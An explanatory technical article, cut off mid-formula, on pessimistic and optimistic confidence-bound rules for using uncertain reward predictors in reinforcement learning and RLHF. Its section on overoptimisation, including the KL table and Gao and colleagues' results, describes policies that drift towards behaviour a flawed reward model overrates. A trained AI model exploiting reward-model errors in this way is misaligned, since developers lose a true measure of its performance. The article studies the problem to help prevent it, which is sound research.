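# Pessimistic and optimistic use of uncertain reward predictors in reinforcement learning

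## Learned reward predictors, their uncertainty and the policies trained on them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to behave in ways that earn more reward, a number that measures how well it has done. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for that number, so developers collect human judgements on a limited sample of behaviour, fit a statistical model to them, and train the program on the model's estimates. This model, called a reward predictor or reward model, will be wrong in places, and the program tends to drift towards behaviour that the predictor overrates. Pessimistic methods guard against this by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. Optimistic methods add the allowance instead, which steers the program towards behaviour where the predictor has little data and new judgements would correct it most.

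### Episodes, policies and bandits

Suppose an expert watches 50 recordings of a robot arm stacking plates and scores each from 0 to 10. Another 5,000 recordings have no score, because the expert's time is expensive. A developer fits a predictor to the 50 scores and uses it to estimate the rest. The estimates will probably be close for recordings that resemble the scored ones, but if none of the 50 shows the arm throwing a plate, the estimate for a thrown plate is little better than a guess.

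Each recording is an episode, one complete run of the task. The arm's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value is the average total reward it earns per episode, and training changes the policy to raise that value. In *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) study this combination of a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. They show that when rewards are a linear function of known features, unlabelled episodes provide information about how actions change the situation but cannot reduce the uncertainty about reward, which requires more scores from the expert.

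A bandit is a one-step problem in which the learner sees a situation, picks one option and receives one reward, and nothing carries over to the next choice. Researchers often treat a language model's answer to a prompt as a bandit choice, even though the model writes the answer word by word. The prompt x is the situation, the whole answer y is the choice, and r(x, y) is its reward. People judge the finished answer, so the individual words have no reward of their own. The learner also doesn't need to learn how the situation changes, because each new word is added to the text before it. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, that leaves the reward as the uncertain quantity.

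### Learning rewards from comparisons

Scores are hard to keep consistent between judges, so developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer. Training a policy on a predictor fitted to such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The link between comparisons and rewards is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

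An answer wins half the time against one with equal reward, 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. As *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, developers fit the predictor by choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. This means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant per prompt. A predicted 7 for an answer about cooking and a predicted 4 for an answer about tax law do not show that the cooking answer is better. The constant doesn't matter when the policy is choosing among answers to the same prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more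 generally that a predictor equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly. However, the constant complicates descriptions of uncertainty, because comparisons can determine the gap between two answers' scores, while the uncertainty about one answer's absolute score depends partly on how the developer set the constant.

### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

Annotators who compare the same two answers typically agree 60 to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The disagreement between annotators is label noise, which remains in each new label however many a developer has already collected. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more labels would remove, such as the doubt about the thrown plate.

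*AERO* (2026), a paper on choosing which comparisons to send for labelling, separates epistemic uncertainty from the unpredictability of the comparison itself by subtraction. It averages several plausible predictors' probabilities that a beats b and computes the entropy of that average, a measure of unpredictability that reaches one bit at 50%. It then subtracts the average entropy of the predictors' individual probabilities, which leaves the epistemic part. If every predictor gives 50%, both quantities are one bit and the difference is zero, because the predictors agree that the comparison is a toss-up. If half give 95% and half give 5%, the average is again 50%, but each predictor alone has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic, and labels would settle which half is right. A method that uses only the total entropy cannot distinguish these cases and may request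 labels for toss-ups.

The predictor has to supply a predicted mean μ and a spread σ, the standard deviation of its epistemic uncertainty, for every item. The most common source of both is an ensemble. Coste and colleagues train five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They use the average of the models' outputs as μ and the disagreement between them as σ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that disagree about the same prompt-answer pairs even though they were trained on the same labels. The other common source is a Bayesian last layer, in which the developer keeps most of the network fixed and computes a probability distribution over the weights of its final layer, which gives a mean and a spread for each answer. With either method, σ is an estimate and can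 be too low. For example, σ is small when all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, because their outputs agree.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the developer now uses the predictor to pick the best of three unscored recordings, all of which truly deserve a 5. The predictor is right on average, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 5.85, because the developer is picking the recording with the most positive error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for this effect. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 1,000 options it would be about 3.2.

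The same bias appears when the options differ in true value. Write m for an estimate and v for a true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate and let j be the option that is truly best. Then

m(i) − v(i) ≥ m(i) − v(j) ≥ m(j) − v(j).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than i. If the estimates are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the overstatement m(i) − v(i) averages zero or more. This average gets smaller as the true values move apart, a pattern that Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their original figures. It also gets smaller when the errors are positively correlated, because an error shared by all the options doesn't change their ranking.

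Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final test score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

An overstated estimate need not mean a bad choice. In the plate example the developer expects 5.85 and gets 5, but every recording was worth 5 and nothing was lost. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when predicted reward equals true reward plus independent noise of mean zero, both normally distributed. The expected true reward at a predicted value p is

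mean + (p − mean) · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If true reward and the predictor's error have equal variances, true reward rises on average by half a point for each extra point of predicted reward, so well-behaved noise of this kind cannot make a policy worse. True reward can fall only if the predictor's overestimates are concentrated on particular behaviour that training can then make common.

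### The KL-regularised objective and overoptimisation

Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The usual measure of how far a new policy π has moved from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the policies coincide. Standard RLHF chooses the policy that maximises

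average predicted reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If π\* denotes the policy on the right, the objective for a single prompt can be written as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined does not affect the optimal policy.

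*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the formula applied to a flawed predictor. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The predictor mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, and assigns rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It looks sound on typical output, where C rarely appears, because it ranks A well above B. With these numbers, the closed form gives the following averages.

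| β | Share of answer C | Predicted reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Predicted reward rises steadily down the table (from 0.620 to 0.625 between the two rows that round to 0.62). True acceptability improves while the policy is replacing B with A, then collapses as C takes over. Overoptimisation is this pattern of predicted reward continuing to rise while true reward stalls or falls. A larger β prevents the decline here, but it penalises every departure from the reference policy in the same way, however much data the predictor has on it.

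Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained predictors of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model. They then optimised against these predictors, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and later fell. The true gain followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the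 results up to n = 60,000. More labels gave better true scores, but predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much additional labels help. In its theoretical model, the largest gain in true reward that a developer can get from M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, is of order √min(log M, K). Once K is well past log M, further optimisation doesn't help because the comparisons provide no more information. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the gain closely followed the √log M curve, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The trend held when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. The theory assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to compare without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover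 methods that use what they have learned so far to decide what to label next.

### Coverage, regret and where the labels come from

A predictor can be accurate on its own data and still produce a bad policy when one is trained on it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model whose average error on past data is arbitrarily small but whose top recommendation yields nothing, because the model fits badly at that recommendation. Coverage describes how well the labelled data represent the behaviour that a given policy would produce. When there are only a few possible answers, one can measure coverage as the smallest ratio of an answer's share of the data to its share under the policy. Hu and colleagues use a version for features that compares the data with the best policy's behaviour.

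If the labels in the three-answer example came from the reference policy, they would cover the truly best policy, which always gives A, with a ratio of 0.49. For the policy at β = 0.005, the ratio is 0.02/0.69, or about 0.03, so labels that are ample for judging the best policy are nearly useless for judging this one.

Regret is the reward a sequence of choices loses compared with the best policy, or with another stated comparison policy. If the best policy has value V\* and the learner uses policies with values V₁ to V_T over T rounds, the regret is the sum of V\* − V_t over those rounds. Regret depends only on true values. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomised experiments, notes that picking the truly best option gives zero regret however inflated its estimate was. The developer who expected 5.85 and got 5 had zero regret despite being disappointed by 0.85.

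In offline learning the dataset is fixed. The developer fits the predictor once, trains a policy and cannot get labels for any strange behaviour the policy produces. In online learning the developer works in labelling rounds. In each round, the current policy generates behaviour, people label some of it, and the developer refits the predictor and retrains the policy. If the policy at β = 0.005 went through a round, roughly two thirds of the answers sent for labelling would be C, and the new labels would soon lower C's predicted reward. If a policy never gave C, people would have no new examples of C to label, and the predictor's error would remain.

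## Lower and upper confidence bounds as rules for choosing

When a predictor gives each option i a predicted mean μ(i) and a spread σ(i), a developer needs a rule for choosing among the options. A pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, μ(i) − kσ(i), where k is a positive number the developer sets in advance. An optimistic rule picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(i) + kσ(i). A greedy rule ignores the spread and picks the option with the highest μ(i).

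Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put all three rules into one family. Their learner has n(i) labels on option i and picks the option with the highest value of

average score + α/√n(i).

A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and α = 0 gives the greedy choice. If every option has the same number of labels, the added term is the same for all of them, so all three rules choose the same option.

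Theoretical work usually replaces kσ(i) with an error bound Γ(i). With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted mean must be within Γ(i) of the true reward r(i) for all options simultaneously. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls such a function an uncertainty quantifier, and its results hold for any method of computing one. The condition has to cover every option because the rule compares them all, and one large overestimate outside its bound can determine which option is chosen.

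When a predictor is linear in known features, Hu and colleagues use the bound Γ = α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the behaviour's feature vector and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled examples plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The bound is small for behaviour whose features resemble those of many labelled examples. If each option has its own single feature and the multiple is one, Γ becomes α/√(n(i) + 1), which is almost the count-based width above.

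### An example with three options

Suppose the robot arm can stack plates in three ways, A, B and C, and an expert has scored 441 attempts from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such scores is likely to stray. For n independent scores, the probability that the average exceeds the true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²), and the same limit applies to falling short. Setting this probability to δ/K, where K is the number of options, and solving for a gives

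width = √(log(K/δ)/(2n)).

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) builds its bounds with this width. Each lower bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K lower bounds fails is at most δ. With K = 3 and δ = 0.1, all three lower bounds hold with probability at least 90%, as do all three upper bounds, and all six hold together with probability at least 80%.

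| Option | Labels | Mean score | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.065 | **0.535** | 0.665 |
| B | 25 | **0.66** | 0.261 | 0.399 | 0.921 |
| C | 16 | 0.62 | 0.326 | 0.294 | **0.946** |

The pessimistic rule selects A, the greedy rule selects B, and the optimistic rule selects C. The evidence doesn't show that any of these choices is wrong, since B's true reward could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.92.

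The width in this table is about 1.3/√n. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on this scale, then σ is 0.5/√n and the width corresponds to k = 2.6. The picks depend on the multiplier. If the width is c/√n, pessimism switches from B to A when c passes 0.4, and optimism switches from B to C when c passes 0.8. When c is very large, the scores no longer affect the choice, so pessimism picks the option with the most labels and optimism picks the one with the fewest.

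### What each rule guarantees

Both guarantees follow from the assumption that the error is at most Γ. E_π denotes the average over the options that a policy π picks, so the policy's value is V(π) = E_π[r]. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises E_π[μ − Γ], and π′ is any policy to compare it with.

1. V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π′) − E_π̂[μ − Γ], because the true reward is never below μ − Γ.
2. V(π′) − E_π̂[μ − Γ] ≤ V(π′) − E_π′[μ − Γ], because no policy has a higher average lower bound than π̂.
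3. The right-hand side equals E_π′[r − μ + Γ], which is at most 2·E_π′[Γ], because r − μ is at most Γ.

The pessimistic policy therefore falls short of the comparison policy by at most twice the error bound, averaged over the comparison policy's choices. Xiao and colleagues give the single-option version, which they call a folklore result with the same logic as older proofs about upper confidence bounds.

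For optimism, let π_t be the policy in round t, chosen to maximise E_π[μ_t + Γ_t] with the estimates available in that round.

1. V(π′) − V(π_t) ≤ E_π′[μ_t + Γ_t] − V(π_t), because the true reward is never above μ_t + Γ_t.
2. E_π′[μ_t + Γ_t] − V(π_t) ≤ E_π_t[μ_t + Γ_t] − V(π_t), because no policy has a higher average upper bound than π_t.
3. The right-hand side equals E_π_t[μ_t − r + Γ_t], which is at most 2·E_π_t[Γ_t].

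The optimistic policy loses at most twice the average error bound, E[Γ], under its own behaviour. A similar argument bounds the greedy policy's loss by E[Γ] under the comparison policy plus E[Γ] under the greedy policy.

In the plate example, pessimism loses at most 0.13 if A is truly best, 0.52 if B is, and 0.65 if C is. Optimism loses at most 0.65 whichever is best, because it picks C, whose width is 0.326. For a single choice in this example, optimism's guarantee is never better than pessimism's.

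The picture changes over many rounds, since each optimistic pick adds a label exactly where the guarantee is weak. Suppose every option starts with one label and Γ is c/√n. Picking option i a total of n(i) times then costs at most

2c(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n(i)) ≤ 4c√n(i).

Summing this over K options and T rounds gives a total loss of at most 4c√(KT), or 4c√(K/T) per round, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on the average loss. The constant c has to grow slowly with T, because the confidence bounds must now hold in every round. Under optimism, the bound on the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the options chosen, and choosing them reduces that uncertainty. Pessimism's guarantee improves only if the learner receives labels on the behaviour of a good comparison policy, and a pessimistic learner may never produce that behaviour itself.

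With a fixed dataset, however, pessimism needs data on far fewer policies than greedy choice does. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) traces this to an asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. It bounds the regret of any rule that maximises an estimate by the sum of two terms. The first is small if the estimate is not much too low for at least one good policy. The second is the largest overestimate of any policy, so a single large overestimate can ruin the result. A greedy learner needs data on every policy to keep the second term small, whereas pessimism removes that term and needs data on only one good policy.

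Buckman and colleagues also argue that greedy learners will often do about as badly as the bound allows. Most possible policies are bad and most have little data, so the policy with the highest estimate is probably both overestimated and bad. How well this argument applies to a task depends on how good the candidate policies are. A language model that stays close to a good reference policy has much better candidates than a robot with random controls.

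### Which errors later labels correct

Suppose the robot now keeps stacking plates and the expert scores every new attempt. An optimistic rule picks C first. If C's new attempts average only 0.5, its mean and the width of its confidence interval both fall. After about 70 more labels, C's upper bound is below A's and the trial of C ends. The robot tests B the same way in between. If A's true reward is 0.60, the robot earns about 7 points less in total from trying C than it would have earned with A. If C turns out to be good, the robot has found a better method.

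A pessimistic robot starts with A and may keep choosing it even if A's true reward is 0.60 and B's is 0.70. New labels narrow A's interval and move its lower bound up towards 0.60, while B's lower bound remains at 0.399 because the robot makes no new attempts at B for the expert to score. The robot then earns 0.1 less per attempt than it would with B, or 100 points less over 1,000 attempts.

A pessimistic robot can recover from some mistakes. If A's true value were 0.3, new labels would eventually pull its lower bound below 0.399 and the robot would switch to B. Under any rule, labels on the chosen option correct an overestimate of it. The rules differ in when the robot avoids an option. Under optimism, it does so only when even the option's upper bound is too low, so the avoided option is very probably worse. Under pessimism, the robot may avoid an option whose lower bound is low only because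 it has rarely been tried. Greedy choice has a similar weakness, because a few unlucky early scores can make the robot abandon a good option permanently.

Sentenac and colleagues construct problems in which the best option has the fewest labels and the pessimistic learner never returns to it after rejecting it once. They prove that the pessimistic learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, while an optimistic learner's regret eventually grows only like √(KT).

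The argument for optimism depends on new feedback, which offline learning doesn't provide. If the expert has left and the robot must use one method from now on, a robot that follows the optimistic rule will choose C and keep using it, even if C's true reward is 0.3. Feedback must also be informative. If an expert judges from a camera angle that hides broken plates, new labels may confirm an overestimate instead of correcting it.

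Optimism also requires that no single mistake do too much harm. A regret bound adds up losses over rounds and assumes that each loss has a limit, which is reasonable for a dropped plate but not for a movement that wrecks the arm. Clinical trials, which Lai and Robbins (1985) suggest in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* as a worthier application than slot machines, are a harder case. They involve treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients, and an optimistic rule would tend to give early patients the treatments with the least evidence. Later patients benefit from the results, but adding up the regret treats harm to one patient as justified by an equal benefit to another.

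Optimism also helps only if the learner has enough time left to use what it finds out. Sentenac and colleagues describe a learner with plenty of data on every option except one. With one round left, an optimistic learner picks the untested option and then has no chance to use the result.

The better choice also depends on how far the new task departs from the old data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects an optimistic and a pessimistic policy from each pool of offline policies before the online task is known, then fine-tunes both for 100,000 steps. Its illustrative example shows that the optimistic policy can adapt better to a new task, while the pessimistic one can do better when the task stays close to the original data. The paper concludes that the offline stage alone is not enough to determine how optimistic to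 be.

### Regret bounds for optimism

Optimism has long been used in online learning. Lai and Robbins first proved a lower limit on regret for rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, the number of choices made, on every problem in a broad class. The regret of such a rule must eventually grow at least as fast as log n times a coefficient that depends on how hard it is to tell each worse option from the best. If rewards are normally distributed with variance s² and an option is worse by Δ, that option contributes 2s²/Δ to the coefficient. Smaller gaps contribute more because the learner needs many more samples to detect them.

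They then built a rule that reaches this limit. It tracks a leader, the option with the highest estimated mean among those with a reasonable share of the samples. The rule compares the other options with the leader in turn, and samples an option if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated mean.

That result describes what happens as n goes to infinity. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a bound that holds at every n for a simpler rule, UCB1. For rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

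average reward + √(2 log n / n(i)).

UCB1's expected regret is at most 8 log n times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options, plus a constant. UCB1 can pick a worse option only if the best option's average is too low by more than its width, the worse option's average is too high by more than its width, or the worse option has fewer than about 8 log n/Δ² samples. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the two errors in the averages are rare enough to add only a constant to the regret. The third condition no longer holds once the learner has picked the worse option about 8 log n/Δ² times.

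The logarithmic bound on loss can take many choices to become useful. When two options' average rewards differ by 0.1, the bound is about 553 after 1,000 choices, but always picking the worse option would lose only 100. After 100,000 choices, the bound is about 921, compared with a loss of 10,000 for always picking the worse option.

Auer and colleagues also tested a rule that explores without optimism. It usually makes the greedy choice but sometimes picks at random, with a probability that falls over time. In simulations of 100,000 choices on seven problems, this rule almost always did best when they tuned it for each problem, but its performance degraded rapidly when they didn't. A variant of UCB1 that accounts for each option's variance usually performed about as well as the tuned rule.

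### Guarantees for pessimism with fixed data

For offline learning, Jin and colleagues extend the 2·E[Γ] guarantee to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, subtracts the error bound Γ from each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest result. The total loss is at most twice the sum of Γ along the path the best policy would take.

Jin and colleagues explain the result by splitting a policy's loss into three parts. The first is the error in the estimates along the best policy's path, which no method can remove without more data. The second is the loss from failing to maximise the estimates, which is zero or less for a learner that maximises them exactly. The third is the overestimation of the learned policy, a bias from picking the highest estimate, which they call spurious correlation. The penalty Γ is the exploration bonus from online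 learning with its sign flipped, and subtracting it makes this third part zero or negative whenever the error bounds hold.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the greedy choice can do badly even with good data. In its example, the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the data come from the best option. If another option appears in the data only once and gives 1, its average is 1 and the greedy learner picks it. The paper proves that for any dataset size of 500 labels or more, there are problems in which the best option supplies over 90% of the data in expectation and the greedy choice still falls short of the best option by nearly 0.3 on average.

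The lower-bound rule avoids this. With N labels and K options, if the best option makes up a share 1/C of the data, the rule's expected loss is of order √(C log(KN)/N). The same result holds when the best option is replaced by any other option that the data cover, so the rule's choice should not be much worse than any well-covered option.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case in which pessimism is not optimal. If the learner knows that more than half of the labels are for the best option, it can ignore the scores and pick the most frequent option, and its error shrinks exponentially with N. No single penalty setting lets the lower-bound rule match that rate and also perform optimally when the best option is rarer. But when the learner faces at least two situations, each with its own best option, as a language model does with different prompts, the lower-bound rule is optimal, up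 to logarithmic factors, at every level of coverage.

### Why the worst case does not favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues show that minimax optimality, the usual standard, doesn't single out pessimism as the correct rule for fixed data. A rule is minimax optimal if its regret on the hardest problem is within a constant factor of the smallest any rule can achieve. They prove that for given numbers of labels, every rule in their family meets this standard up to logarithmic factors, as long as α is no larger in either direction than the confidence width requires. The regret on the hardest problem is of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of labels on the least-labelled option.

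The data can't show whether a barely tested option is somewhat better or somewhat worse than the rest. Pessimism errs if the option is better, and optimism errs if it is worse, so the two rules are about equally bad when each is judged only on the problem that is harder for it.

This doesn't contradict the guarantees for pessimism. As Sentenac and colleagues point out, Rashidinejad and colleagues fix how well the data cover the best option, while Xiao and colleagues allow any option to be the best, including the one with the fewest labels. Fixing the coverage excludes the problems on which pessimism does worst.

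The rules behave very differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well when at least one good option has many labels, and optimism does well when all the options worse than some good one have many labels and so can be ruled out. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 options. They also proved that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem.

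The condition that favours pessimism is easier to meet. If a random half of ten options has unlimited labels and the others have one each, the regret bound for pessimism is lower than the bound for optimism with probability at least 251/252. With two options, one of them well labelled, the guaranteed probability falls to one half. Both figures assume that the well-labelled options are chosen at random, but real datasets usually come from a policy that someone was already using. This helps pessimism if the policy was good and hurts it if the policy was bad.

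Xiao and colleagues propose a standard that does separate the rules. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. Pessimism keeps this ratio within a logarithmic factor on all problems, while for optimism and the greedy choice it can become arbitrarily large. Under this standard, a learner must do well exactly when the data are informative about the best option, which is what pessimism is good at. A developer who expects that the best option has rarely been tried has little reason to adopt this standard.

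A more practical standard is the policy that produced the data, which Sentenac and colleagues call the logging policy. It is often the system already in use, and its operator will want any replacement to be at least nearly as good. The data cover the logging policy's choices by definition, so the pessimistic guarantee applies to it. In the plate example, it picks A, B and C in proportions of 400, 25 and 16. Pessimism can fall short of the logging policy by at most 0.17, which is twice the average of the three widths weighted by these proportions. The limit is 0.35 for the greedy choice and 0.65 for optimism. If more labels arrived in the same proportions, all three limits would shrink, but pessimism's would remain the smallest.

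### Unknown rewards and known randomness

A lower confidence bound on the mean reward penalises uncertainty about the mean, which is different from aversion to variable outcomes. Writers nevertheless often describe pessimism as a form of risk aversion. Xiao and colleagues mention this name for the lower-bound rule, and *DROP* (2024), a paper on combining optimism and pessimism, lists sensitivity to risk among the advantages of pessimism.

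Suppose method D stacks the plates perfectly half the time and fails completely otherwise, while method E always earns exactly 0.45. Each has 10,000 labels. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the width is 0.012 for both, so the lower bounds are 0.488 for D and 0.438 for E. The pessimistic rule selects D even though half of its attempts fail, because the expert knows D's average almost exactly. A risk-averse developer might instead subtract the standard deviation of single outcomes, which is 0.5 for D and zero for E, and pick E. More labels shrink the pessimistic penalty towards zero but leave D's risk penalty at 0.5.

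A person may reasonably have either preference. Xiao and colleagues cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 result that someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, will maximise expected utility under the least favourable of several plausible probability distributions. Such a person dislikes not knowing the odds, but could still accept a gamble with known odds at its average value.

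Known randomness affects an error bound indirectly, because a noisy option needs more labels before its average is reliable. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares Hoeffding-style bounds, which assume the largest possible variability for every option, with Bernstein-style bounds, which use the estimated variance of the outcomes. Under Bernstein-style bounds, an option with consistent results gets a smaller penalty for the same number of labels. Both penalties shrink to zero as labels accumulate.

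The distinction also matters when a developer builds the predictor. If σ includes label noise, then μ − kσ penalises options on which annotators disagree, and collecting more labels will not remove that penalty.

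## Penalised and inflated reward labels for unlabelled episodes

In the plate example, the expert scored 50 recordings and left 5,000 unscored. The unscored recordings still show how the arm and the plates move, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for every transition, which consists of a situation, an action and the next situation. The developer can fill in the missing rewards with the predicted mean, a lower confidence bound or an upper confidence bound. A cruder option is to ignore the predictor and give every unscored transition a reward of zero.

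### Zero labels

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a crude method called unlabeled data sharing (UDS). UDS gives every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, where zero stands for the lowest reward the task allows. The labelled transitions keep their true rewards, and an offline algorithm trains on all the data together.

Labelling every unscored recording 0 can undervalue good behaviour, but it doesn't overvalue bad behaviour. Suppose careful stacking is worth 0.9 and throwing plates is worth 0, but no scored recording shows a throw and the predictor wrongly gives throws 0.95. A policy trained on the predictor's labels learns to throw plates. If unscored recordings are labelled 0 instead, throws get 0. The average label for careful stacking might fall to 0.1, because its unscored recordings also get 0, but it still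 ranks above throwing.

Yu and colleagues make the same point with a formula for the loss that wrong labels cause:

reward bias = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ (share in the data − share under the policy) · (true reward − average label).

The sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task. Training makes pairs with high labels more common under the policy than in the data, so the left bracket is negative for them. Zero labels are never above the true reward, so the product for these pairs is zero or negative and doesn't add to the loss. If a predictor overestimates the reward of one of these pairs, both brackets are negative and the product adds to the loss.

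Zero labels can preserve the ranking of good behaviour. If the expert scores one in ten recordings of every method and the rest are labelled zero, a method worth 0.9 has an average label of 0.09 and one worth 0.6 has an average of 0.06. The policy then benefits from the extra data without a change in which method ranks higher. In Yu and colleagues' bound, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the effective task length, while the error from reward bias grows only in proportion to it. Zero labels therefore tend to help in long tasks with a lot of unlabelled data.

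Their experiments used conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. In one maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, they combined 10,000 labelled expert transitions with a larger unlabelled set. Training with zero as the reward for the unlabelled data scored 82.7, close to the 83.1 with true rewards. Training on the labelled data alone scored 17.2, and using a learned reward predictor scored 0. When they checked their multi-task data, they found that about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task in question, so zero was the wrong label for more than half of it.

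On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adding unlabelled data with zero reward labels lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9 when the labelled data came from a mediocre policy and the unlabelled data from random behaviour. The random data added little good behaviour or useful coverage to make up for the wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues kept only the unlabelled transitions with high estimated values, the score rose to 33.2.

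Some of the success of zero labels may come from the offline algorithms rather than the labels. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that these algorithms can learn good policies on many benchmark datasets even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. The algorithms' own pessimism favours policies that stay within the behaviour in the data, which produces a good policy when that behaviour is good. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the labels were useful.

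### The penalised label

Hu and colleagues' method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), labels each unscored transition with a lower confidence bound on its reward. It starts with ridge regression on the labelled transitions, which finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large weights. The predicted reward for features φ is φ·θ̂.

Many other weights would fit the labels almost as well. PDS collects them in a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ for which

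(θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) ≤ α².

As before, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled transitions plus ν times the identity matrix. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where there are many labels and wide where there are few. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ if

α = √ν + r_max · √(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + N₀/(νd))),

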